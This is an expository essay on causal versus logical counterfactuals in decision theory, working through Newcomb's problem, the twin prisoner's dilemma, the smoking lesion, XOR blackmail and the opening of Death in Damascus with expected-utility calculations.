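# Logical and Causal Counterfactuals in Decision Theory: Whether the Conflict Can Be Tolerated

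## Two ways of asking what would happen if I chose otherwise

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. To compare her options, she has to work out what would happen if she took each one. She will take only one, so for the others she needs counterfactuals, which are claims about how things would go if something were different from how it is. Decision theorists disagree about how much of the world she should change when she imagines choosing otherwise.

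In causal decision theory, the agent imagines changing only her own act, works out what that act would cause, and holds fixed everything it wouldn't cause. In logical decision theory, she imagines changing the output of her decision procedure, along with whatever other people or machines do because they run the same procedure or have predicted it. The two methods give the same answer for most everyday choices, but they can favour opposite acts when somebody has predicted the agent or reasons exactly as she does.

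### One formula, three readings

An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities have to depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He mistakenly treats his chance of passing as fixed, when studying raises it.

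Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared formula like this:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed so far, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is a number for how much she values o. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where she does a after observing x. The disagreement is entirely about how to read the hooked arrow. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, proved a theorem in 1999 that covers any theory of this form, however the arrow is read. Rival theorists can therefore agree on how to value prospects while disagreeing about which prospects an act has.

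The agent makes an altered copy of her model of the world for each option, computes the expected utility in each copy, and takes the option that scores highest. She builds these copies from her beliefs but does not believe them, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to notes on scratch paper.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the arrow is ordinary conditional probability. The agent treats "I do a" as a piece of news, updates on it, and asks how good a world she should then expect:

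EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V ∣ Obs = x, Act = a)

E stands for expectation, V for the utility of the outcome, and the vertical bar for "given". In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) paraphrases the rule as taking the actions you would be glad to hear you had taken.

However, good news and good consequences can diverge. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with a standard pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim about what would have happened without Oswald's shot. EDT relies on conditionals of the first sort. In Arbital's example of the resulting trouble, a parasite makes the people it infects fonder of cats. You meet a charming cat that a vet has certified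 free of the parasite. If you pet it, an onlooker will think you 10% more likely to be infected already, so under EDT you should not pet it, even though petting this cat cannot infect anybody. Some evidentialists reply that an agent who notices her own urge to pet the cat already has this evidence, so petting it adds none. Critics of this "tickle defence" doubt that agents always know their own motives well enough for it to work.

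CDT replaces conditioning with an intervention:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V ∣ do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires the agent's model to include a graph as well as probabilities, with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the variable Act to a without directly changing any other variable. She then follows the arrows out of Act and recomputes the probabilities of the variables they reach. All other variables keep their probabilities. In the cat case, the infection is a cause of the petting, so its probability does not change and the CDT agent pets the cat.

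Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, keeps the same surgery and moves the point of the cut:

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V ∣ do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution and G is her graph. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the graph that stands for the output of her decision function on those inputs, so the graph has to contain mathematical facts as well as physical ones. It might, for example, include a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. When she sets the FDT variable to some act a, arrows lead from it to her own act, to the acts of anyone who runs the same function, and to the predictions of anyone who has modelled it accurately. No arrow leads to the parasite, because whether she is infected does not depend on her decision function, so the FDT agent pets the cat as well.

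All three rules give the same advice whenever the act is correlated with other things only because it causes them, as in the case of the student and his exam.

### This act, or every instance of it

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, observes that if he had typed different words today, tomorrow would plainly be different, if only because different words would appear on the page. But he could say nothing that seemed clearly true about how yesterday would have been different. In a causal counterfactual, which builds on this asymmetry, the agent supposes a different present and lets the future change accordingly, but holds the past fixed.

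The causal counterfactual is also about one position in the world. In Lewis's own version of CDT, the agent weighs "dependency hypotheses", maximally specific claims about how the things he cares about depend causally on *his present* acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about acts in general. A deliberating agent thinks of her act in the first person, and capturing that thought requires a "centred" world, which is a possible world with a marker showing which individual is the agent, and where and when she is deciding. In that sense the causal counterfactual is indexical, tied to "I", "here" and "now". Suppose an exact duplicate of the agent sits in another building. The marker is only on the agent, so when she imagines raising her hand, the duplicate's hand stays still in the situation she imagines.

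The logical counterfactual has no such marker. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. A word printed twice on a page is one type with two tokens. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, the particular event of her doing a, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, which changes every token. A 2010 forum post, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, puts the attitude this requires more bluntly: "You're all your copies at once."

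Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to explain what connects the tokens. If 6288 + 1048 is entered into two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too. A cosmic ray might have struck a circuit, but the inference is still good, and it needs no signal between the two machines. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function.

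If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her writing depends on the output both causally and subjunctively. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Subjunctive dependence does not require a common cause. All calculators on Earth share some history, but the output of a calculator built by humans would equally match that of one built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves.

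In the same example, suppose that the machine in Paris had shown 7337. In the causal counterfactual, something interfered with that one display, so the machine in Tokyo still shows 7336. In the logical counterfactual, 6288 + 1048 equals 7337, so both machines show 7337. This second supposition contradicts arithmetic, which makes it a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

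The choice between causal and logical counterfactuals can also matter outside arithmetic, for example in an election. In Arbital's example, Kang has 50,220 votes and Kodos has 50,833. A Kang supporter who stayed at home asks what would have happened if she had voted. The causal answer is that Kang would have had 50,221 votes and still lost. Counting this way has an odd consequence. If Kang wins by 8,001 to 8,000, each of his voters can truly say that he would have lost had she voted for Kodos, but if he wins by 8,003 to 8,000, none of them can. The logical answer can differ from the causal one if, in the first election, the abstainer was one of 700 Kang supporters who all decided whether to vote by the same reasoning and all stayed at home. If that reasoning had favoured voting, all 700 would have voted, and Kang would have won with 50,920 votes. She would cast only one ballot herself on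 either reading, but whether she should credit her decision with one vote or with 700 depends on which counterfactual she ought to use.

### Acting on what one has seen, or on a policy

The formulas above also differ in how the agent uses her observations. The rule for CDT conditions on Obs = x, so the agent first discards every possibility that her observation has ruled out and then compares acts within what remains. In the rule for FDT, x appears only in the name of the variable on which she intervenes, so a new observation changes which variable she sets but does not remove any possibilities from her model.

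Decision theorists call the first kind of agent updateful and the second kind updateless. An updateless agent naturally chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum where the idea took shape, defines the optimal agent as the one whose policy is best according to her prior beliefs, the ones she held before observing anything.

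Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) presented the idea as a design for a machine that runs a program S. S takes the machine's memories and sensory data as an input X and returns an output. Dai pictures the universe as a larger program that calls S at some point. For each possible output Y, the machine estimates how the programs it cares about would run if S returned Y on input X, including programs that contain no copy of S but do contain something logically equivalent to it. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility, and it never sets the probability of a ruled-out world to zero.

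Such a machine still takes evidence into account, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the machine must state the probability of red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. It gets the best average score over all possible orders of drawing by answering with the share of red balls among those left. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same answers. The two approaches differ only where the agent's response to one observation makes a difference in worlds where she never makes that observation.

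Dai's first version chose one output at a time, and this caused trouble of its own. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, win a prize only if they name different letters. If each considers only the output for its own number, both may settle on A. An agent who chooses the entire policy at once can pick "1 says A, 2 says B". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out this improved version of updateless decision theory (UDT):

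UDT: find the policy f\* that maximises EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), then on input X return f\*(X)

E ranges over possible histories of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E on the supposition that she implements f.

The choice of counterfactual is independent of the choice about updating, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) combines the options for each to get six theories. D stands for the agent's decision, Obs for her observations, R for her decision rule and U for utility. When she has a single decision to make, her decision rule amounts to her policy.

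| | Evidential: condition | Causal: intervene in a physical model | Functional: intervene in a logical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | EDT: E[U ∣ D, Obs] | CDT: E[U ∣ do(D), Obs] | Updateful FDT: E[U ∣ do(D), Obs] |
| Updateless | Updateless EDT: E[U ∣ R] | Updateless CDT: E[U ∣ do(R)] | FDT: E[U ∣ do(R)] |

The causal and functional columns contain identical formulas, but the agent applies them to different models. MacDermott and colleagues explain the difference with two machines that each compile (translate) the same source code into a working policy. Intervening on the result of compiling the code in one machine leaves the other machine unchanged, while intervening on how the code compiles wherever it occurs changes both.

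Updateless CDT shows why the two axes should be distinguished. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a smaller sum behind. The updateless causal agent leaves the smaller sum because her policy is among the physical causes of the prediction. But she defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same code, because her policy has no physical effect on the twin's. Choosing a policy in advance gives her some of the benefits FDT agents get, but it does not turn her causal counterfactuals into logical ones.

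The table simplifies the literature. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT formula chooses an act given the current observation, but they say they prefer a version that chooses among policies, and MacDermott and colleagues adopt that version for simplicity. Dai meant his theory to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues would rather class it with the functional theories, because the kind of dependence he had in mind looks the same as theirs. They also think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs no logical graph, and it seems to differ from FDT only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which closely resembles the cat case and which some philosophers regard as badly defined.

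### Origins and the state of the dispute

The causal reading came first. Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested that an agent facing it should use the probabilities of counterfactual conditionals instead of conditional probabilities. Gibbard and Harper developed this suggestion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), where they distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. They wrote that it is rational for a person to ask what would happen if he performed each act. Lewis published his own version, which uses dependency hypotheses, in 1981. The logical reading developed largely outside academic philosophy. Yudkowsky and Soares count Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) among its forerunners. Dai's post appeared in 2009, and a year later Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory represented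 the agent's choice as the output of an abstract computation inside a causal graph. FDT succeeded that work in 2017. The whole family is now called "logical decision theory", and according to Arbital, no member of it is clearly ahead of the others in every respect.

Soares has since described the causal and logical readings as two theories of counterfactuals that are each internally consistent but contradict each other. He is fairly confident that no argument would make a CDT agent wish to adopt FDT's counterfactuals, or an FDT agent wish to adopt CDT's. He holds that people naturally have both intuitions and must use something else to decide between them.

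The claim of consistency is safer for causal counterfactuals, because Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment. For logical counterfactuals, it holds only if someone can supply the graph. The claim about intuitions is also open to doubt, since some people who accept FDT say they had to be argued into it. Still, a voter who wonders what would happen if everyone who thinks as she does stayed home has, without any theory, come close to asking the logical question.

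The two counterfactuals can be treated as answers to different questions, as with the calculator display that showed 7337, and then they don't contradict each other. But the abstaining voter has one decision to make, and she still needs to know which answer should guide it. A theorist could keep both counterfactuals and look for a principle for when to use each, reduce one to the other, or give one up. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* attempts a reduction. It treats the logical theorists' advice as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory that is supposed to yield the same recommendations. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop choosing by the causal counterfactual, because they argue that agents who use the logical one end up better off. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects that standard of rationality.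 He accepts that in some problems most people who choose irrationally will leave with a million dollars, while most who choose rationally will leave with a thousand.

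## Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). A predictor has already guessed which she will do. If it expected her to take only box B, it put the million inside; otherwise, it left the box empty. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor was right in 99% of past cases and has now left. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

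### What each act is worth

An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. Her act and the prediction both lie downstream of that output, so in her model box B is 99% likely to be full if the function returns "one box" and 1% likely to be full if it returns "both":

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

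An EDT agent gets the same figures by conditioning on each act, unless she is already certain what she will do and so cannot condition on doing anything else. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for her one-boxing in one passage. This is a slip, since 0.99 times a million is $990,000.)

A CDT agent intervenes only on her act, which has no effect on what is in the box. She therefore uses the same probability p that box B is full in both calculations:

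EU(one box) = p × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever p is, she expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes. Causal theorists often put this as a dominance argument, on which two-boxing is better because it yields $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty.

She doesn't need to know p to choose, but she can work it out. If she realizes she will take both boxes, she should expect that the predictor foresaw this, so p is about 0.01. If she were sure of taking one box, p would be about 0.99.

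| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, if she expects to take both (p = 0.01) | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, if she expects to take one (p = 0.99) | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Causal and logical theorists agree that someone who is going to take both boxes can expect $11,000, and that someone who is going to take one can expect $990,000. They disagree only about what she would get from the act she is not going to take. If she takes both boxes, a causal theorist thinks she would have been $1,000 worse off taking one, while a logical theorist thinks she would have been $979,000 better off.

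The bottom row of the table looks like an objection to FDT. An FDT agent is nearly certain that she will one-box, so she is about 99% sure that the million is there, and it seems she should take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that when she imagines two-boxing, she has to imagine her decision function returning something else, which changes the prediction as well. They compare this to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false. She thinks it is a mistake to vary her act while holding fixed an accurate prediction of it, but she doesn't believe that any signal travels back to the predictor.

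The causal counterfactual is also odd, most clearly when the predictor never errs. A CDT agent who took both boxes and left with $1,000 will say that if he had taken only one, he would have left with nothing. But in that scenario, an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. Causal theorists accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Howard Sobel in holding that a perfect predictor does not change the character of the problem. On this view, a one-boxer facing such a predictor is certain to get the million, but would still have done better by taking both boxes.

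The predictor does not have to be anywhere near perfect for the two calculations to conflict. Write M for the million, T for the thousand, and q for the predictor's accuracy. The logical value of one-boxing is qM, and the logical value of two-boxing is (1 − q)M + T. One-boxing comes out ahead when

qM > (1 − q)M + T, that is, when q > ½(1 + T/M) = 0.5005

So the logical calculation favours one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, while the causal calculation favours two boxes at every accuracy. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the same threshold for the evidential calculation in a slightly more general form. His threshold applies to the average of the predictor's success rates with one-boxers and two-boxers, which may differ. For example, if a predictor was always right about two-boxers but recognised only two in every thousand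 one-boxers, the average would be 50.1%, and the expected value would be $2,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. A logical theorist can use the threshold only if the predictor is accurate because it models the agent's reasoning, and predictors that use cruder signs raise separate difficulties.

### The other prisoner as a predictor

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

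The CDT agent notes that her choice won't affect her twin's and that she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever the twin does. She defects, her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. The FDT agent asks what the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude, since both will act on that conclusion. She prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so she cooperates and gets the million.

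These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argues that this is no coincidence. He redescribes defecting as taking $1,000 from a transparent box. Each prisoner then faces a problem with three features: he can take a thousand or leave it; he may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he will; and he gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves her thousand. Newcomb's problem shares the first two features. Its third is that the chooser gets the million if and only if somebody has predicted that he will leave his thousand.

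Lewis closes the gap in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to form a belief about what the chooser will do. It is enough that some process before, during or after the choice has a result that *could* justify a prediction, and that the million depends on that result. The best such process is simulation, in which a replica of the chooser is put in a replica of his predicament to see whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, but the easiest one to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. She may be a poor replica, but her choice only has to be more than 50.05% reliable as a guide to his.

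Lewis concludes that people who one-box because the predictor is reliable and people who cooperate because the prisoners are alike hold "one opinion in two guises". He rejects that opinion, and would take the thousand however reliable the predictor, and defect however certain he was that the other prisoner would choose as he did. He also uses the identity of the two problems to answer those who refuse to have intuitions about such fanciful cases, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

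The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, reports an objection from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. In game theory, each prisoner treats the other's choice as independent of her own. Bermúdez argues that once she is confident they will choose alike, she is reasoning about an uncertain fact about the world rather than strategically about an opponent, so she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, Lewis cannot count every ordinary prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem. The twin version is still a Newcomb problem, whether or not we call it a prisoner's dilemma, because its players know they are alike.

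Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines an exact double in another half of the universe, who would throw a stone whenever he did. To kill a bird there, Leslie only has to throw a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is not true causation but is just as good for making sure things get done. Lewis could grant every prediction in this story, but he would deny that a chooser may count the double's throw among the results of her own throw.

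### What it means to change my policy

In MacDermott and colleagues' graphs of the twin case, this disagreement is about a single arrow. The players are the two machines from the previous section, which compile the same source code. The arrow depends on what it means to change "my policy".

If I change only what my own machine compiles, the source code is a common cause of my policy and my twin's in the graph, with no arrow between the two policies. Setting my policy to "cooperate" leaves hers unchanged, so I should defect. If I change how the code compiles everywhere, the graph has an arrow from my policy to hers, so I should cooperate.

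Both graphs fit the fact that the twins always match, so an observer could watch any number of pairs play without learning which graph to use. An EDT agent doesn't need to know, because she conditions on her own decision, learns what the shared code does, and cooperates on either graph. For the causal graph, MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would supply the missing information, in which similar agents are randomly assigned acts or policies that no predictor can foresee, and the results are recorded. They know of no comparable procedure for the logical graph, a lack they call FDT's epistemic problem, because nobody can make a piece of code compile differently everywhere.

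Their analysis also qualifies Lewis's claim that the two problems are the same. Lewis's argument requires only that the *act* cannot affect the million, which is true in both problems. But an updateless CDT agent treats them differently, because her policy helped cause the prediction but not her twin's choice. If the predictor had obtained her source code independently and run it on its own machine, she would have no more influence on the prediction than on a twin's choice, and by the same reasoning she should take both boxes. Her decision in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how the predictor gets its information, which Lewis treated as inessential.

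### The smoking lesion

So far an FDT agent and an EDT agent have made the same choices. The traditional case for telling them apart is the smoking lesion, a problem due to Brian Skyrms. In the problem, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

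Gibbard and Harper saw that this is Newcomb's problem with new labels. The lesion corresponds to the disposition to take both boxes, cancer to the prediction of two-boxing, and smoking to taking the extra thousand. An EDT agent who thinks that smokers have the lesion and abstainers don't can reuse her old figures, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, so she abstains. A CDT agent can also reuse his old figures, and he smokes because his chance of cancer is the same either way. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either one-box and abstain or two-box and smoke.

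An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. She needs a different graph for each, because the predictor models her decision function and the lesion does not. In Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis, the lesion changes what people like, so there are two possible versions of her, one that enjoys smoking and one that mildly dislikes it, and each runs the decision function with its own preferences. The first version controls her body if she has the lesion, and the second does if she doesn't. She can't tell by introspection which one it is. She intervenes on the output for the version that enjoys smoking. Setting this output to "smoke" or "refrain" doesn't change the probability that she has the lesion, which she puts at p, or the probability of cancer given the lesion. The output "smoke" gains her $1,000 if she has the lesion and doesn't affect what she does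 if she lacks it, so she expects to gain p × $1,000 by smoking.

Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem differ even by a causal theorist's standards. His argument responds to the suspicion that the graphs for the two problems were drawn to get the desired answers. A CDT agent would sign a contract that binds her to one-box if it took effect before the predictor made its prediction, because the contract would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. It would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. But she would not sign a contract that binds her never to smoke, even if it were free and took effect before any cancer had spread, because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without improving her chances of survival.

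The argument refutes the claim that one-boxing and abstaining are either both right or both wrong. It doesn't show that she ought to one-box without a contract. If somebody offers her the first contract a minute after the prediction, she will refuse it, because it can then only cost her $1,000. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, classes Newcomb's problem as a common-cause problem, in which an earlier state of the agent causes both her choice and the prediction. On that view, it isn't strange to want to influence the common cause while one can and to take both boxes once it is too late. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and Joyce both accept the resulting inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a theory the correct account of rational choice if its followers want to abandon it before the next such problem.

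The lesion problem is a poor test of EDT, however. If the agent lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, so the correlation that would make smoking evidence of the lesion doesn't exist. The problem also requires her to choose without knowing whether she likes smoking. Bermúdez, in the essay that thiagovscoelho summarises, uses this to strengthen the tickle defence, according to which an agent who notices her urge to smoke already has the evidence that smoking would give her. He argues that her liking for smoking is part of her payoffs, and that if she doesn't know her payoffs, she isn't facing a decision problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it.

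They prefer a case they call XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains this rule. An EDT agent pays, because given that the letter has arrived, paying proves that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, since the termites don't depend on the payment either causally or logically. The tickle defence doesn't help the EDT agent, because she would pay even if she knew her own motives perfectly. The case does not separate FDT from every evidential theory, though. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the disagreement over this problem is between the updateful versions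 of the two theories, and an updateless EDT agent, who evaluates policies before any letter arrives, refuses to pay.

### Who ends up richer

One-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. The best-known argument for one-boxing is a taunt based on this fact: "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?"

Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The predictor has put a million in the box only for people who are disposed to choose badly. A rational chooser who finds the box empty has had bad luck, but she is still right to take the thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a causal theorist can recommend cultivating a disposition to one-box before facing the problem. The theorist would then say that acquiring the disposition was rational but that the act it produces is not.

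One can design a problem that rewards a foolish rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who always choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor that enriches those people and punishes everyone else. Their wealth would persuade nobody to adopt the rule, because we already know from other problems that it is a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT has no such record of failure, and that causal theorists can't explain away the money one-boxers win by calling one-boxing irrational, because whether it is irrational is the point in dispute.

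They also think Newcomb's problem is fair and the alphabetical problem is not. The alphabetical predictor pays people for using a particular decision procedure, whereas Newcomb's predictor fills the box for anyone who predictably takes only one box, however she reaches that decision. Roughly, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

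Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. The game seems fair by the rough definition, because the punishment depends only on acts, yet it is plainly rigged against the FDT agent. A better comparison would have each agent play against a copy of herself, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for translating problems this way.

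The word "depends" raises a further difficulty. The contents of box B depend causally on what the predictor learned about the agent earlier, not on what she does in front of the boxes. They depend on her behaviour in the problem only if subjunctive dependence counts. A causal theorist who rejects logical counterfactuals therefore has no reason to agree that Newcomb's problem meets the standard.

The dominance argument for two-boxing has the same weakness, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. The claim that two-boxing is better whether the box is full or empty depends on varying the act while holding the contents fixed, which is how a CDT agent constructs her counterfactuals. If one instead holds fixed the relation between the agent's decision function and the prediction, switching from one box to two makes her poorer. EDT also has a notion of dominance, under which abstaining dominates smoking,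 so causal theorists who appeal to dominance are restating their own view.

The argument from wealth does not avoid this circle. It starts from averages that assume no counterfactual. Anyone who counted the winnings would find that one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, as every party to the dispute would have predicted. But if a causal theorist sorts the choosers by what was in box B, the two-boxers in each group have $1,000 more than the one-boxers. An agent can't use either set of figures to choose until she decides which group she would have belonged to if she had chosen otherwise. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that a two-boxer would have been rich if he had taken one box, they use a logical counterfactual to put him among the people with full boxes, whereas a causal theorist leaves him among those with empty ones.

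So each side relies on its own counterfactuals at the decisive step. The argument from wealth is stronger when the question is what kind of agent to be. Yudkowsky and Soares note that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and a causal theorist can agree if she began following it before the prediction. The two sides disagree about whether the choice that a good disposition later produces is also a good choice.

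How one takes the averages also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by what its followers would get on average if they faced a problem repeatedly.

*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) builds on Lewis's identity and a result from game theory to argue that one should take both boxes in a single round but only one if the rounds go on indefinitely. In a long series, each choice can influence later predictions, which gives even a CDT agent a causal reason to one-box, so only averages over separate, one-off encounters bear on the dispute.

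### Horgan's backtracking reading

Terence Horgan described much of this deadlock decades before FDT. In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981), he asked how to understand "if I took one box". As thiagovscoelho recounts it, he began from Lewis's view that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how we read them. On the standard reading, we hold the past fixed and say that if the match hadn't been struck, it wouldn't have lit. In special contexts we "backtrack", reasoning from a changed event to a changed past, and say that if the match hadn't lit, it wouldn't have been struck. Horgan argued that Newcomb's problem calls for backtracking. On that reading, if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there.

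English usage doesn't settle which reading of the counterfactuals is correct. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper need the standard, non-backtracking reading. Before choosing, an agent might say both "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have predicted it". On the non-backtracking reading, one of these is false even if the predictor never errs, and it is doubtful that English usage requires this. But a causal theorist can still say that agents should act on the non-backtracking reading, whatever the words ordinarily mean.

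John Martin Fischer went further and claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals as true and still rely on dominance. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) argues that this fails and defends the usual view that the right choice is determined by whether the prediction counterfactually depends on the act.

Horgan's backtracking counterfactual differs slightly from the logical one. When an FDT agent considers a different choice, she supposes the past to be different only where something in it depended on her decision function. Backtracking alone has no such limit. If I may reason from my taking one box back to the prediction, it seems I may also reason from my not smoking back to the absence of a lesion, and then I should not smoke.

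Horgan also tried to settle the matter without counterfactuals, by asking what the chooser has the power to do, and found parallel arguments for two-boxing and one-boxing. Both assume an infallible predictor. The two-boxer reasons that the box is either full or empty. If it is full, she has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 or nothing, so in either case she should take both boxes. The one-boxer reasons that she knows she will act as predicted, even though she doesn't yet know what she will do. She therefore lacks the power to falsify the prediction, and the only outcomes within her power are $1,000 with both boxes and $1,000,000 with one. The two-boxer treats the contents of the box as beyond her control, while the one-boxer treats the match between prediction and act as beyond hers.

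Horgan favoured one-boxing, but he could show only that a chooser is permitted, but not required, to ignore the outcomes in which the predictor errs. He came to see the problem as a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two principles of rationality conflict.

The one-boxer assumes she can know that she will act as predicted, and thiagovscoelho disputes this. He argues that she must know both the prediction and her act, or else know of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no decision to make, and if it leaves her deliberation open, she can't be sure that her act will match the prediction. He concludes that nobody can rationally believe that she faces Newcomb's problem. But the mechanism might work through the deliberation itself. I can know that two sound calculators will agree on a sum before I have read either display. Similarly, a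 woman who knows that her twin will weigh the same reasons in the same way can know that they will agree while she is still deciding.

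## Death in Damascus and bets on the past: what it costs to hold the past fixed

Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who is sure she will take both boxes still thinks taking both is best. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper described a problem in which a CDT agent has no ratifiable choice, because whichever option she expects to take, the other looks better to her.

### Death in Damascus

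A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death predicted which city she would be in and chose that one. His predictions are almost never wrong, and he can't change his plans now. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. Otherwise she survives. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and fleeing costs $1,000.

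Let p be her credence that she will stay. If we treat Death as infallible for simplicity, p is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. A CDT agent holds his location fixed when she compares her options:

EU(stay) = (1 − p) × $1,000,000

EU(flee) = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 to her and fleeing $899,000. If she is 90% sure that she will flee, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000. Both acts are worth $499,500 when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares value the life at $1,000 and set the cost of fleeing at $1, which gives the same threshold.

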